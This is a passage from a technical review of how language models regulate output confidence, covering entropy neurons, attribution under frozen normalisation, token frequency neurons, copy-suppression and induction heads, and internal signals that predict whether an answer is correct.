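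Arora and colleagues' subject-verb agreement test provides a little more evidence, because they evaluated their circuits of about 200 neurons on the original model, with nothing frozen and all other neurons set to their averages. If the circuits left out entropy neurons, the omission did little damage to the average logit difference. But setting an entropy neuron to its average preserves its usual effect on the divisor, so the experiment doesn't show whether these neurons matter on prompts where their activations are unusual.

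The frozen divisor can cause errors for ordinary components too. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested direct logit attribution, which divides a component's output by the stored divisor and multiplies it by the unembedding. They compared the score for each attention head in GPT-2 Small with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream and recalculated the divisor. On 1,000 sequences, the average error was 49 per cent of the average effect, with a confidence interval from 30 to 66 per cent. This figure doesn't measure the error in probability or entropy, because one logit doesn't determine confidence.

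Entropy neurons are a worse case because freezing can remove them from an explanation altogether. In an attribution graph, a last-layer feature that writes only into the null space has an edge of zero to every output token, so its influence score is zero and pruning removes it. The error also affects earlier components. If an attention head makes the model less certain by activating an entropy neuron, the frozen gradient at that neuron is zero, so the head gets no credit for this effect.

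### Entropy as the objective

It might seem that the problem comes from attributing a logit, and that attributing entropy would solve it. It doesn't. With frozen normalisation, the score of any last-layer component is

Σⱼ (∂F/∂zⱼ) dⱼ,

where dⱼ is what the component adds to logit j after division by the fixed divisor. Choosing a different objective F changes the slopes ∂F/∂zⱼ, but every dⱼ is zero for a neuron that writes only into the null space. The sum is then zero whatever the objective is.

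These are the entropy scores for the toy network at (3, 1, 4), in nats:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ (entropy neuron) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen normalisation | −0.658 | 0.219 | 0 | −0.439 |
| Live normalisation | −0.507 | 0.236 | 0.270 | 0 |
| Ablation | −0.190 | 0.172 | 0.189 | 0.172 |

(The sums come from unrounded scores.) Frozen normalisation still gives the entropy neuron a score of zero, even though removing the neuron would lower entropy by 0.189 nats. Someone using these scores to explain why the model is unsure would conclude that the second option has too much support. That support accounts for part of the uncertainty, but the neuron contributes slightly more.

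Integrated gradients doesn't help if each backward pass treats the normalisation divisor as a constant. If we increase the third coordinate gradually from 0 to 4, the gradient computed this way is zero at every step. When the gradient also accounts for changes in the divisor, the same path attributes 0.189 to the neuron.

### Scoring the scale separately

The difference between the live and frozen scores can be useful in itself. For a network with RMSNorm, suppose a component adds the vector c to the final stream x. Its live entropy score is then the frozen score plus

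(c · x / ‖x‖²) × Var(z),

where Var(z), the variance of the logits under the model's probabilities, is again the rate at which entropy rises as all the logits shrink together. The fraction is the component's share of the squared length of the stream. It is negative if the component makes the stream shorter.

In the toy network, the variance is 0.439 and the entropy neuron provides 16/26 of the squared length, so its scale score is 0.439 × 16/26 = 0.270. The first two coordinates have scale scores of 0.152 and 0.017. The three scores sum to 0.439, which cancels the sum of the frozen scores. Reporting frozen and scale scores separately would keep the frozen scores additive while showing which components act on the scale.

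Stolfo and colleagues separate the same two effects using ablation. The gradient version would be much faster for many neurons, but the published experiments on entropy neurons don't test it. It would also have the same saturation problem as entropy gradients, so an important neuron could get a tiny scale score when the model is almost certain.

### Testing neurons by ablation

Ablation that recalculates the normalisation divisor has the best evidence. Stolfo and colleagues used it to measure the total effect in their experiments, and it detected entropy neurons in several model families. It takes fairly little compute for last-layer neurons, because one can change the neuron's contribution to the stored residual stream and recalculate only the normalisation, unembedding and softmax. Neurons in earlier layers take more compute because later layers also respond to the change and must be rerun.

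The same test works for learned features. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as combinations of learned features. Some features that are active on a large share of tokens point into the null space of the unembedding. Ablating a few of these changed output entropy far more than ablating random features did, and a further intervention reduced the change, which suggests the effect passes through RMSNorm. Other features in the null space had a negligible effect on entropy. Alignment with the null space is therefore a good way to find candidates, but ablation is still needed to check whether each one affects entropy.

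Individual ablations can exaggerate the importance of neurons that work together. Suppose that two neurons each contribute 2 to the third coordinate of the toy network, instead of one contributing 4. Removing either raises the top probability from 0.913 to 0.961, an increase of 0.048. Removing both raises it to 0.978, an increase of 0.065, which is less than the 0.096 given by adding the individual effects. Stolfo and colleagues found several entropy neurons in one layer of GPT-2 Small, so it would make sense to ablate them as a group as well as one by one.

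### New gradient rules and models without normalisation

Newer gradient rules don't necessarily bring back the effect of the divisor. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) introduces GIM, a method that changes the backward pass in three ways. It recalculates attention at a temperature of 2, because parts of an attention layer can compensate for each other and hide their effects. It divides the gradient by the number of signals where signals multiply, and it freezes the divisor in every normalisation layer. GIM may well improve attributions of attention, but because the divisor is frozen, a last-layer neuron in the null space still scores zero.

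Another approach is to change the model so that it has no divisor to freeze. Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models while replacing their normalisation layers, one at a time, with division by a fixed number. In the resulting version of GPT-2 Small, the error of direct logit attribution fell to zero. But attribution patching didn't become significantly more accurate, so normalisation was apparently not its main source of error.

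This does little to explain the original model's confidence, because it disables the mechanism in question. Baroni and colleagues confirm that GPT-2's entropy neurons, which they call confidence neurons, are inactive in the normalisation-free models, which supports the idea that these neurons had worked through normalisation. Removing normalisation may also make a model overconfident. Without it, GPT-2 XL, the largest version, did almost as well as the original on most text, but its average loss on one dataset rose from 2.44 to 130. A very small number of samples caused the increase, and Baroni and colleagues suspect the model had become extremely overconfident on them.

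Experiments by Kanavalau and colleagues help explain why the final normalisation matters so much for confidence. It stops a network from becoming more confident just by making its final residual stream longer, which could otherwise reduce the loss on correct predictions by making all the logits larger. When they removed the final normalisation from small models trained on simple stories, the logits grew rapidly unless they added a penalty to control the stream's length.

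Kanavalau and colleagues' default method removes only the normalisation layers inside the network and keeps the final one. This increased the loss by 0.7 to 1.5 per cent compared with ordinary models. Such a model might be useful for studying confidence, because a component could still change the scale of the logits, but only at one known step. They didn't look for entropy neurons in these models, so it isn't clear whether the models would still have them.

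## Which other components raise or lower uncertainty?

Entropy neurons change a model's confidence by rescaling all the logits. Other components change it by raising or lowering the logits of particular tokens, such as common words or words that have already appeared in the text. Some attention heads affect confidence in both ways, by changing the logits of particular tokens and by activating entropy neurons.

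### Neurons that follow word frequency

If a language model had no idea what came next, its best guess would be to give each token a probability equal to its share of all text. Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia 410M leans this way: when its output was less certain, it was usually closer to the overall token frequencies. They measured the distance with the KL divergence,

D(f‖p) = Σₜ fₜ ln(fₜ/pₜ),

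where fₜ is token t's share of the training text and pₜ is its probability in the output. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. The team chose Pythia because its training text is public, so they could count the tokens.

They then looked for neurons that control this distance. They turned the frequencies into a direction v in the space of logits, with one entry for each token:

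vₜ = ln fₜ − average of ln f over the vocabulary.

Adding a multiple of v to the logits favours common tokens, and subtracting it favours rare ones. The test for each neuron compares total and direct effects, as it did for entropy neurons. This time, the team calculated the direct effect by putting back whatever the ablation had changed along v, instead of keeping the divisor fixed:

l̃ = l′ + [(l·v − l′·v)/‖v‖²] v,

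where l contains the original logits and l′ those after the ablation. If a neuron works mainly by favouring common or rare tokens, this correction undoes most of the ablation, and 1 − direct/total is large.

Several neurons in the last layer of Pythia 410M passed this test, and the team named them token frequency neurons. Ablating them changed the divergence about as much as ablating some of the entropy neurons. In Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, the frequency direction accounted for around 60 per cent of the effect of the clearest examples. In GPT-2 Small, however, the entropy neurons had a much larger influence on the divergence, so token frequency neurons may matter less there. (OpenAI hasn't released GPT-2's training text, so the team estimated its frequencies from 500 million tokens of similar web pages.)

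One of these neurons, number 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M, raises entropy and moves the output closer to the token frequencies. Surprisingly, it does so by lowering the logits of common tokens. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model tends to predict common tokens more often than they occur, so lowering their logits brings the output closer to the true frequencies.

Suppose a language has four words. "The" makes up 70 per cent of all text, and the other three make up 10 per cent each. A neuron lowers the logit of "the" by 1.054 and doesn't change the others. The table shows its effect on two outputs, one with logits (3, 0, 0, 0), where "the" is the most likely word, and one with logits (0, 3, 0, 0), where a rarer word is the most likely.

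| Leading word | Entropy before | Entropy after | Divergence before | Divergence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.529 | 0.940 | 0.10 | 0 |
| A rarer word | 0.529 | 0.441 | 1.90 | 2.61 |

In the first output, "the" has a probability of 0.870, which is too high even for such a common word. The neuron lowers this probability and brings the output exactly into line with the frequencies. In the second output, the same push makes the model more certain and moves the output further from the frequencies. Whether a token frequency neuron raises or lowers entropy therefore depends on which word is most probable.

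This may explain an odd result from the same study. When the team gave Pythia 410M repeated text, neuron 417 became more active. Resetting its activation to the level before the repetition raised entropy, so the extra activity was making the model more confident. Repeated text lets a model predict rare words with near certainty, and suppressing common words then removes competition for the right answer. The neuron's extra activity slightly improved predictions that were already good and made bad ones considerably worse, the reverse of the hedging that Stolfo and colleagues saw in GPT-2's strongest entropy neuron.

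### Attention heads that suppress copying

Attributing entropy to attention heads goes back at least to *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023). The paper studies one head in GPT-2 Small, L10H7. The name means layer 10, head 7, both counted from zero, so the head is in the second-to-last layer.

Attention head L10H7 corrects a common mistake. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again, since words that have appeared once often reappear. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The head's weights show the same pattern across the vocabulary. For 84.7 per cent of tokens, attending to the token makes it one of the ten that the head suppresses most. Removing everything the head does except this mechanism preserved 76.9 per cent of its effect on the output, measured by KL divergence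 on web text.

In an appendix, they calculate the entropy of the output with and without each head's contribution to the final logits. Most heads lower entropy, as expected in a network trained to predict the next word, but L10H7 raises it more than any other head. L11H10 and L8H10, which also reduce confidence in particular tokens, stand out too.

They used the same approach for calibration. Their overconfidence score measures the gap between the model's calibration curve and a perfect one, scaled so that a perfectly calibrated model scores 0 and a model that is always completely certain scores 1. Most heads increase the score, while L10H7 reduces it. They also write in the appendix that removing L10H7 takes the model from overconfident to underconfident, but this contradicts the rest of the result, so the direction is probably reversed. A model can have a low score and still be poorly calibrated,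 because overconfidence at some probabilities can cancel underconfidence at others.

It would be easy to conclude that training produced L10H7 in order to keep the model calibrated. McDougall and colleagues doubt that this follows, and suggest three possible reasons why such heads form:

- Extreme confidence gains little when the model is right and costs a lot when it is wrong, so a head that limits confidence reduces the loss.
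- Early heads learn to copy words too readily, and later heads learn to correct them. Better calibration would then be a side effect.
- GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to produce logits, which biases it towards repeating the current token. The head might cancel this bias.

The third explanation can't fully account for the behavior, since the team also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models that use separate matrices. The calibration results fit both the first and second explanations. One proposed test is to check during training whether the heads appear when other heads start copying. Until someone runs this test, "copy suppression head" is a safer description than "calibration head".

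The mechanism also suggests that the head won't always raise entropy. Suppressing the leading word, "love", narrows its lead and makes the output less certain. But once "war" is clearly ahead, suppressing "love" further makes the output more certain again. The appendix gives averages, so one would have to check whether the head raises or lowers entropy on a single prompt.

Subtracting a head's output from the final logits also ignores how the outputs of later heads would change if that head were missing. L11H10 also suppresses copying, and does so more when L10H7 hasn't already suppressed the word. Up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the loss passes through L11H10. An ablation that lets L11H10's output change could therefore make L10H7 look less important for confidence than it is, because L11H10 would make up for part of the missing suppression.

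### From repeated text to entropy neurons

Induction heads do nearly the opposite of L10H7. When a passage repeats, they find what followed the current token last time and predict it again. After "Mr. Smith … Mr.", for example, an induction head makes "Smith" more likely. These predictions usually make a model very confident, so repeated text is a good setting for studying what limits confidence.

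Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of web text followed by the same 100 tokens again. Loss and entropy fell sharply in the second half. The activations of four of the six entropy neurons they studied changed substantially, and entropy neurons changed more than nearly all other neurons in the last layer.

To see what these changes did, the team prevented each neuron's activation in the second half from rising above its average in the first half. Restricting the strongest neuron, number 2378, reduced entropy by up to 70 per cent, so it had been making the model much less certain. Restricting two of the others slightly raised entropy, so not every neuron in the group increases uncertainty. The effect of restricting neuron 2378 was smaller on natural text, reducing entropy by up to 20 per cent in web pages where a phrase of six tokens occurred twice.

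Neuron 2870, by contrast, is highly active for the first few tokens of a repetition and then becomes less active. That makes sense as a precaution, because the second "Mr." might introduce someone else, whereas twenty matching tokens are fairly strong evidence that the text is repeating.

The team next tested whether induction heads cause the entropy neurons to respond. Attention heads often attend to the first token of a text when inactive, so the team switched off induction heads by forcing their attention there. Switching off L5H1, the strongest induction head, reduced the average activation of neuron 2378 from about 9 to about 4. Switching off two more induction heads as well brought the activation close to its level on text without repetition. Switching off ordinary heads from the same layers had little effect.

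The neuron seems to respond more to repetition than to which word comes next. When Stolfo and colleagues replaced L5H1's output with its average over repeated text, which removes information about specific words, the neuron's activation fell only from about 9 to about 8. But adding the same average to text that wasn't repeating didn't activate the neuron much. They suspect that later components pass the signal on only when there is a second sign of repetition.

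This chain also shows that attribution can get the sign of a component's effect wrong. The team calculated each earlier component's direct contribution to the entropy neurons by multiplying its output by the neuron's input weights. For most of the neurons that become more active on repeated text, the induction heads' direct contribution was negative, and repetition made it more negative. But switching off the heads made these neurons less active, so the heads' total effect on them must be positive.

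Both results can be right, because the heads also act through the layers in between. If an induction head directly subtracts 1 from a neuron's input but also causes a later MLP to add 4, its direct effect is −1 and its total effect is +3. In GPT-2 Small, the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 and one attention head in the last layer make large positive contributions, so they probably relay the induction heads' effect. Overall, induction heads activate the entropy neurons, but someone who looked only at direct contributions would conclude that they make the model more confident by suppressing those neurons.

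### Answers based on retrieved documents

Repeated text is artificial, but many practical systems rely on copying. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, and the model should base its answer on them. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) tested whether induction heads and entropy neurons also interact in this setting in *INTRYGUE*.

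They measured how inactive a head is with a number they call the SinkRate. For each position j in the text, they add up the attention it receives from the tokens of the answer and divide by the number of answer tokens that could attend to it. The SinkRate is the largest of these values:

SinkRate = maxⱼ (Σᵢ αᵢⱼ / wⱼ),

where αᵢⱼ is the attention from answer token i to position j, and wⱼ is the number of answer tokens that can see position j. A high SinkRate means that the head keeps attending to one position, often a punctuation mark, and is probably idle.

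The team averaged the SinkRate over a model's five strongest induction heads. In four combinations of model and dataset, the heads were less active when the answer contained claims that the documents didn't support. This average distinguished these hallucinations from supported answers with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.73. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen supported answer, so random guessing gives 0.5.

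Next came the ablations, on questions about short passages from a dataset called CoQA. The main results were as follows:

- Replacing the induction heads' outputs with their averages made correct answers less probable and raised entropy, compared with doing the same to random heads. The team ran this test on correct answers for which the heads had been highly active.
- The same intervention usually reduced the activation of entropy neurons in all three models tested, while removing random heads made almost no difference.
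- Setting 30 entropy neurons to their averages lowered entropy consistently. Doing this to 50 random neurons from the same layer changed it very little.

Across answers, most entropy neurons were more active when the induction heads were more active. So induction heads lower entropy by supporting the copied answer and raise it by activating entropy neurons. Removing the heads raises entropy overall, so the first effect is larger.

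The entropy neurons in this study are the last-layer neurons with the lowest LogitVar, which measures how unevenly a neuron affects the logits. Stolfo and colleagues had measured how much of each neuron's effect depends on the final normalisation, but Kuleshova and colleagues didn't. Their ablation is good evidence that the group raises entropy, but only indirect evidence that it does so through the normalisation's divisor.

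They argue that this second effect makes entropy a poor warning sign for hallucinations, because a model can look uncertain when it has correctly copied its answer from a document. They therefore multiply the entropy by the SinkRate, which lowers the score when induction heads are active. With Mistral-7B on a set of search questions, the new score achieved an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.67 for the highest entropy in the answer. On CoQA it made little difference. Averaging the entropy over the answer came within 0.01 of the new score in five of six models, and was slightly better in Mistral-7B.

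CoQA answers are short, and about a tenth of them are "yes" or "no", which the model has to work out rather than copy. On these answers, the new method raised the share of false alarms from 31 to 43 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. The signal also measures only whether an answer follows the documents, so a model that copies a false statement from them gets a low score.

SinkRate predicts hallucinations on its own, so combining it with entropy could improve detection even if entropy neurons did nothing. Better detection therefore doesn't show that entropy neurons were the problem. A more direct test would be to ablate the entropy neurons and see whether ordinary entropy then separates good answers from bad ones.

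### When the prompt contradicts stored knowledge

If entropy neurons suppress copying, removing them might make a model more likely to answer from its prompt. *Context Copying Modulation* tests this with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The answer "Italy" counts as using the context, "France" counts as using what the model learned in training, and any other answer counts as neither.

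The study set the entropy neurons in the last layer to their average values and compared the effect with doing the same to 100 random sets of the same number of neurons. It concludes that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. The table shows how many answers changed, with the average for the random sets in brackets.

| Model | All answers that changed type | From stored knowledge to context | From neither to context |
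|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 0.0% (1.2%) | 3.3% (0.4%) |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.1% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.0% (0.7%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 0.4% (0.2%) | 2.5% (0.3%) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.5% | 2.2% (0.6%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% | 0.5% (0.9%) | 6.2% (0.2%) |

At most one answer in a hundred changed. In four of the models, the clearest shift was from answers that matched neither source to answers from the context. The study's theory is mainly about shifts from stored knowledge to the context. Mistral 7B was the only model where removing entropy neurons caused clearly more of these shifts than removing random neurons. In GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 3, removing random neurons caused more. In Mistral and Pythia, 7 to 9 per cent of the random sets changed at least as many answers overall as the entropy neurons did. The evidence that entropy neurons generally help settle conflicts between stored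 knowledge and context is therefore weak.

The results also depend heavily on the value that replaces the activation. In Llama 3 8B, replacing it with the average changed 0.5 per cent of answers, while an unusually high value changed 99.5 per cent. In GPT-2, the median changed 0.2 per cent and the most common value changed 93.8 per cent. Changes that large suggest the intervention has disrupted the model, so they are weak evidence of what the neurons normally do.

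One should expect small effects here because the study always took the model's most probable token, and rescaling the logits can't change which token that is. Any changed answers must come from other effects of the neurons. To test whether the neurons regulate confidence during such conflicts, a study would have to compare the entropy of the outputs, even when the answer stays the same.

### What happens after post-training

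Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruction tuning often makes models overconfident, and a change in the entropy neurons would be a natural explanation. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for such a change by comparing the original Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with post-trained versions. Post-training includes instruction tuning.

They found none that could account for the difference in confidence. Mostly the same neurons qualify as entropy neurons before and after post-training, and their distributions are similar, so post-training probably doesn't create or destroy entropy neurons. But the same neurons could still become more or less active on the same question, and comparing which neurons qualify wouldn't reveal that. Ablating the entropy neurons in both versions and comparing the changes in entropy would be a stronger test.

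Baroni and colleagues found a similar limit using a different approach. In GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three strongest entropy neurons together lowered entropy by more than 3 per cent but changed the loss by only 0.1 per cent. With the three neurons ablated, the original model and a version without normalisation had the same entropy, about 2.785 nats, but their losses still differed by about 2 per cent. They conclude that versions without normalisation are overconfident for more complex reasons than the disabling of these neurons.

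Some of the causes may lie in earlier layers. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares the pre-trained and post-trained versions of a model layer by layer, using the output distribution that each layer's state implies. When both versions gave the same answer, their layers differed very little, which the paper interprets as a drift in confidence alone. When the answers differed, a sharp difference appeared at an intermediate layer. Post-training seems to have changed how the model reaches its answer in those cases, and neurons in the last layer can't cause a difference that appears in an earlier one.

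Correcting overconfident mistakes by changing attention heads provides further evidence that earlier components matter. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) reports that this improved both accuracy and calibration in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on SciQ, a set of science questions. It did better than adjusting the output with a temperature. The choice of method matters, though, since an older way of steering attention heads made both measures much worse in Mistral 7B. Even a successful correction doesn't prove that the heads caused the overconfidence, because one component can compensate for a problem that another created.

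Most components known to affect entropy are in the last two layers, partly because researchers have looked there. Stolfo and colleagues expect that other mechanisms for regulating confidence exist.

| Component | How it acts | Effect on entropy | Models tested | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token frequency neurons | Favour common or rare tokens | Raise or lower it, depending on the text | Pythia 410M and 1B, GPT-2 Small | Ablation with and without the frequency direction |
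| Copy-suppressing heads | Lower the logits of words already in the text | Raise it on average | GPT-2 Small | Subtraction of each head's output |
| Induction heads | Support the copied token, but also activate entropy neurons | Lower it overall | GPT-2 Small for repeated text, several open models for retrieved documents | Ablation compared with other heads |
| Entropy neurons on repeated text | Rescale the logits | Mostly raise it, though two lower it slightly | GPT-2 Small | Limits on activation |
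| Entropy neurons with retrieved documents | Probably rescale the logits | Raise it | Three open models | Ablation compared with random neurons |
| Entropy neurons when the prompt contradicts stored knowledge | Unclear | Not measured, and few answers change | GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B, Phi-1.5, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | Ablation compared with random neurons |
| Entropy neurons after post-training | Largely the same neurons as before | Don't explain the change in confidence | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | Comparison of neurons before and after |

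## Do confident and uncertain predictions look different inside the network?

A flat output distribution can arise in at least three ways. The network may support every candidate only weakly, for example when a question concerns an obscure person. It may strongly support rival candidates, perhaps when the prompt contradicts something the model learned in training. Or it may strongly support one candidate until the last layer, where entropy neurons scale all the logits down.

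The table gives an example of each with four possible tokens. The numbers make all three outputs equally uncertain.

| | Weak support | Strong rivals | Late scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits before any scaling | (2.33, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 4, 0, 0) | (8, 0, 0, 0) |
| Final logits | (2.33, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 4, 0, 0) | (2.33, 0, 0, 0) |
| Top probability | 0.774 | 0.491 (twice) | 0.774 |
| Output entropy (nats) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
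| Entropy without the scaling neuron | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.009 |

Per-token contributions show when there are strong rivals, because two candidates receive large positive contributions. But an attribution that freezes the final normalisation can't distinguish weak support from late scaling, since the contributions add up to (2.33, 0, 0, 0) in both cases. Ablating the scaling neuron and recalculating the divisor does distinguish them, as does comparing the predictions implied by successive layers. With late scaling, the prediction should be confident until it flattens at the end, whereas with weak support it should be flat throughout.

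Real cases will often fall in between. Because of the final normalisation, support for the candidates can be weak only relative to the rest of the residual stream. Entropy neurons also weaken it in this sense, by adding length in directions that favour no token. The difference is whether that extra length comes from a few late neurons or from many components throughout the network.

Nobody seems to have sorted real predictions into these groups. The available studies mostly test whether an internal measurement separates right answers from wrong ones. They report AUROC, where random guessing gives 0.5.

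### Predictions at intermediate layers

Applying the unembedding to the residual stream after an earlier layer gives a rough idea of what the model would predict if it stopped there. Researchers call this the logit lens. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, used it to measure four things at every layer:

- the entropy of the implied prediction
- the rank of the token that the model finally produced
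- the surprisal of that token
- whether the token was among the likeliest ones that together cover a given share of the probability.

They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict from these measurements whether the answer was right. They tested it on six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The classifier achieved an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 on the trivia dataset TriviaQA and 0.71 to 0.94 on MMLU. Asking the models to rate their own confidence from 0 to 100 gave 0.51 to 0.78 on TriviaQA and 0.49 to 0.63 on MMLU. In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, though, the classifier beat the better of two ways of asking for the model's confidence by less than 0.01 on TriviaQA.

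Liu and colleagues tested whether the earlier layers contain information that the output doesn't by training one classifier on the final layer alone and another on all the other layers. The classifier without the final layer did better in all six models. Since the final-layer classifier had access to output entropy, the earlier layers seem to contain extra information about correctness. It isn't clear how much of this information comes from the earlier layers' entropy, because the classifiers always used entropy together with the other measurements. On TriviaQA, the most useful individual measurements were the final layer's entropy and surprisal.

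A random forest can use any pattern that separates right answers from wrong ones, so its success doesn't show whether the distributions for wrong answers are flat from the start or become flat at the end. The readout could also miss late scaling, because the formula Liu and colleagues give multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding without applying the final normalisation. If their code does the same, a neuron that acts only through the normalisation's divisor would have almost no effect on the measured entropy.

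Another of their measurements is closer to the idea of weak support. They compared the implied predictions immediately before and after each MLP, on the theory that a model draws more on its stored knowledge when that knowledge includes the answer. The size of these changes predicted correctness fairly well on TriviaQA (AUROC 0.72 to 0.77) but hardly at all on MMLU (0.54 to 0.56). Low scores might indicate weak support, but high scores don't necessarily indicate confidence, because the measurement has no sign and an MLP that flattens the prediction can score as high as one that sharpens it.

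### How hard it is to change the answer

Another approach is to disturb the network and see how easily its answer changes. Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, first find the token that the network seems most ready to produce. They read out a prediction from each of the last ten layers just before the answer begins, using a linear approximation of the remaining layers, and take the token that comes top most often. They then push the residual stream h towards or away from this token in all ten layers:

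h ← h + α (‖h‖/‖v‖) v,

where v is the direction for the token. With α = 0.1, the push is a tenth as long as the stream. They increase the size of α from 0.01 to 0.50 in steps of 0.01 until the meaning of the answer changes. The smallest α that changes it is the causal robustness margin.

The team tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B on five sets of questions. Right answers had a larger average margin than wrong ones in all 15 combinations of model and question set. For example, Llama's average margin on TriviaQA was 0.151 for right answers and 0.047 for wrong ones. The margin also tended to be larger when token entropy (the output entropy averaged over the answer's tokens) was low. This relationship varied a lot in strength, and Gemma often had low entropy whether the margin was small or large.

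The table shows how well the margin and token entropy detect wrong answers, separately and together. Each value is the average AUROC over the three models.

| Questions | Margin alone | Token entropy alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.576 | 0.515 | 0.570 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.735 | 0.813 | 0.828 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.629 | 0.687 | 0.668 |
| PopQA (often obscure facts) | 0.701 | 0.817 | 0.828 |
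| SciQ (science) | 0.671 | 0.695 | 0.724 |

Token entropy was the better single predictor on every dataset except TruthfulQA, where it was hardly better than guessing. Adding the margin helped in 11 of the 15 combinations and hurt in the other four, which included all three models on MedQA. The average gain was about 0.02, so the margin contains only a little information that token entropy lacks.

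The TruthfulQA results show that wrong answers can be stable too. Gemma's wrong answers on these questions had an average margin of 0.112, larger than the average for its right answers on any of the other datasets. The same was true of Qwen. A common misconception may be well supported inside the network because it appeared often in the training data. A large margin is therefore better evidence that an answer is stable than that it is correct.

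Komanduri and colleagues also tested whether training a model on new facts increases the margin. They fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia facts about one group of people and things, and held out a second group. In Llama, accuracy on the first group rose from 11 to 55 per cent, and the average margin rose from 0.042 to 0.060. The margin for the second group fell slightly. This supports a link between knowledge and stability, but the evidence from Qwen is much weaker. Its margin rose by 0.018 for the trained facts and by 0.016 for the held-out ones, so most of the increase probably came from fine-tuning in general.

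A small margin could mean either weak support or strong rivals. The team's results show some sign of strong rivals. When they applied the smallest push that would change a wrong answer, between 3 and 25 per cent of the wrong answers became right on the four datasets without multiple-choice options. In many of these cases, the right answer was already the token that most often ranked first across the layers, although the model had produced a different one.

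Late scaling, by contrast, should produce high entropy with a large margin. It shrinks the top answer's lead and the effect of an earlier push by the same proportion, so the answer should be about as hard to change as it was without the scaling. Entropy and margin together could therefore help identify predictions that entropy neurons have flattened. Ablating those neurons for predictions with high entropy and large margins could test this.

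### Attention that hasn't settled

Confident and uncertain predictions might also differ in how the network gathers information. Some attention heads focus on one earlier token, while others spread their weight over many. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, measure the spread of a head that gives weight aⱼ to token j as

1 − Σⱼ aⱼ².

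It is 0 if all the weight is on one token, 0.75 if the head divides its weight equally among four tokens, and 0.99 if it divides it equally among a hundred. It also equals the sum of the diagonal slopes of the head's softmax, which measure how strongly each attention weight responds to a small change in its own score. The weights of a focused head hardly respond, for the same reason that a confident output has tiny gradients.

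Ostmeier and colleagues suspect that training stabilizes the attention patterns behind well-learned associations. Widely spread attention would then suggest that an answer has little basis in the training data. They tested this on 1,000 trivia questions at five stages in the training of a small model, OLMo-2-1B. Between each stage and the next, attention spread fell more for the questions whose right answers gained the most probability than for most other questions. The effect was very consistent but tiny, with a pooled value of 0.0035.

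To predict whether an answer is right, they simply average the spread over all heads. This requires no training, and across five models and five datasets it achieved an average AUROC of 0.736, compared with 0.646 for token entropy. The advantage depended strongly on the model:

| Model | Token entropy | Attention spread |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.580 | 0.815 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.628 | 0.821 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.576 | 0.800 |
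| Gemma 4 12B | 0.706 | 0.733 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.723 | 0.536 |

In the Qwen models, attention spread contains a lot of information about correctness that token entropy lacks. In Llama, the only one of the five models that doesn't write out its reasoning before answering, attention spread barely predicts correctness, while token entropy predicts it well. The two measures might complement each other, but Ostmeier and colleagues don't combine them.

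Text length may explain part of the difference. A head can spread its weight over more tokens in a long text, and a reasoning model may well write more when a question is hard. None of the nine comparison methods uses text length, so we can't tell how much the spread of attention adds beyond it.

Training a classifier on the individual heads raised the average AUROC to 0.867, but only when the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions. On other datasets it fell to 0.74, no better than the simple average. (The abstract claims that the simple average matches a classifier trained on hidden states and moved to a new dataset. An appendix puts that classifier at only 0.62, so the match seems to be with the classifier trained on attention spread.)

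None of this tests whether attention spread separates confident outputs from uncertain ones. Attention entropy is only weakly related to output entropy (see the first section), so a network could gather information from many places and still produce a confident output. The spread also doesn't show which candidates the information supports.

### Predictable words and sensitive answers

Entropy can also describe the prompt. Shilpika and colleagues score how much each word of a prompt affects the response. They also calculate what they call contextual entropy, which is the entropy of the probabilities of all the tokens that could have stood in the word's place, given the rest of the prompt. It measures how predictable the word is, so it can be high even when the model is certain of its response.

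In tests of eight small models on seven prompts, contextual entropy was usually low for words with attribution scores near zero and high for words with large positive or negative scores. In GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, however, many words were hard to predict but made little difference to the response, which the team interprets as a sign of poor training.

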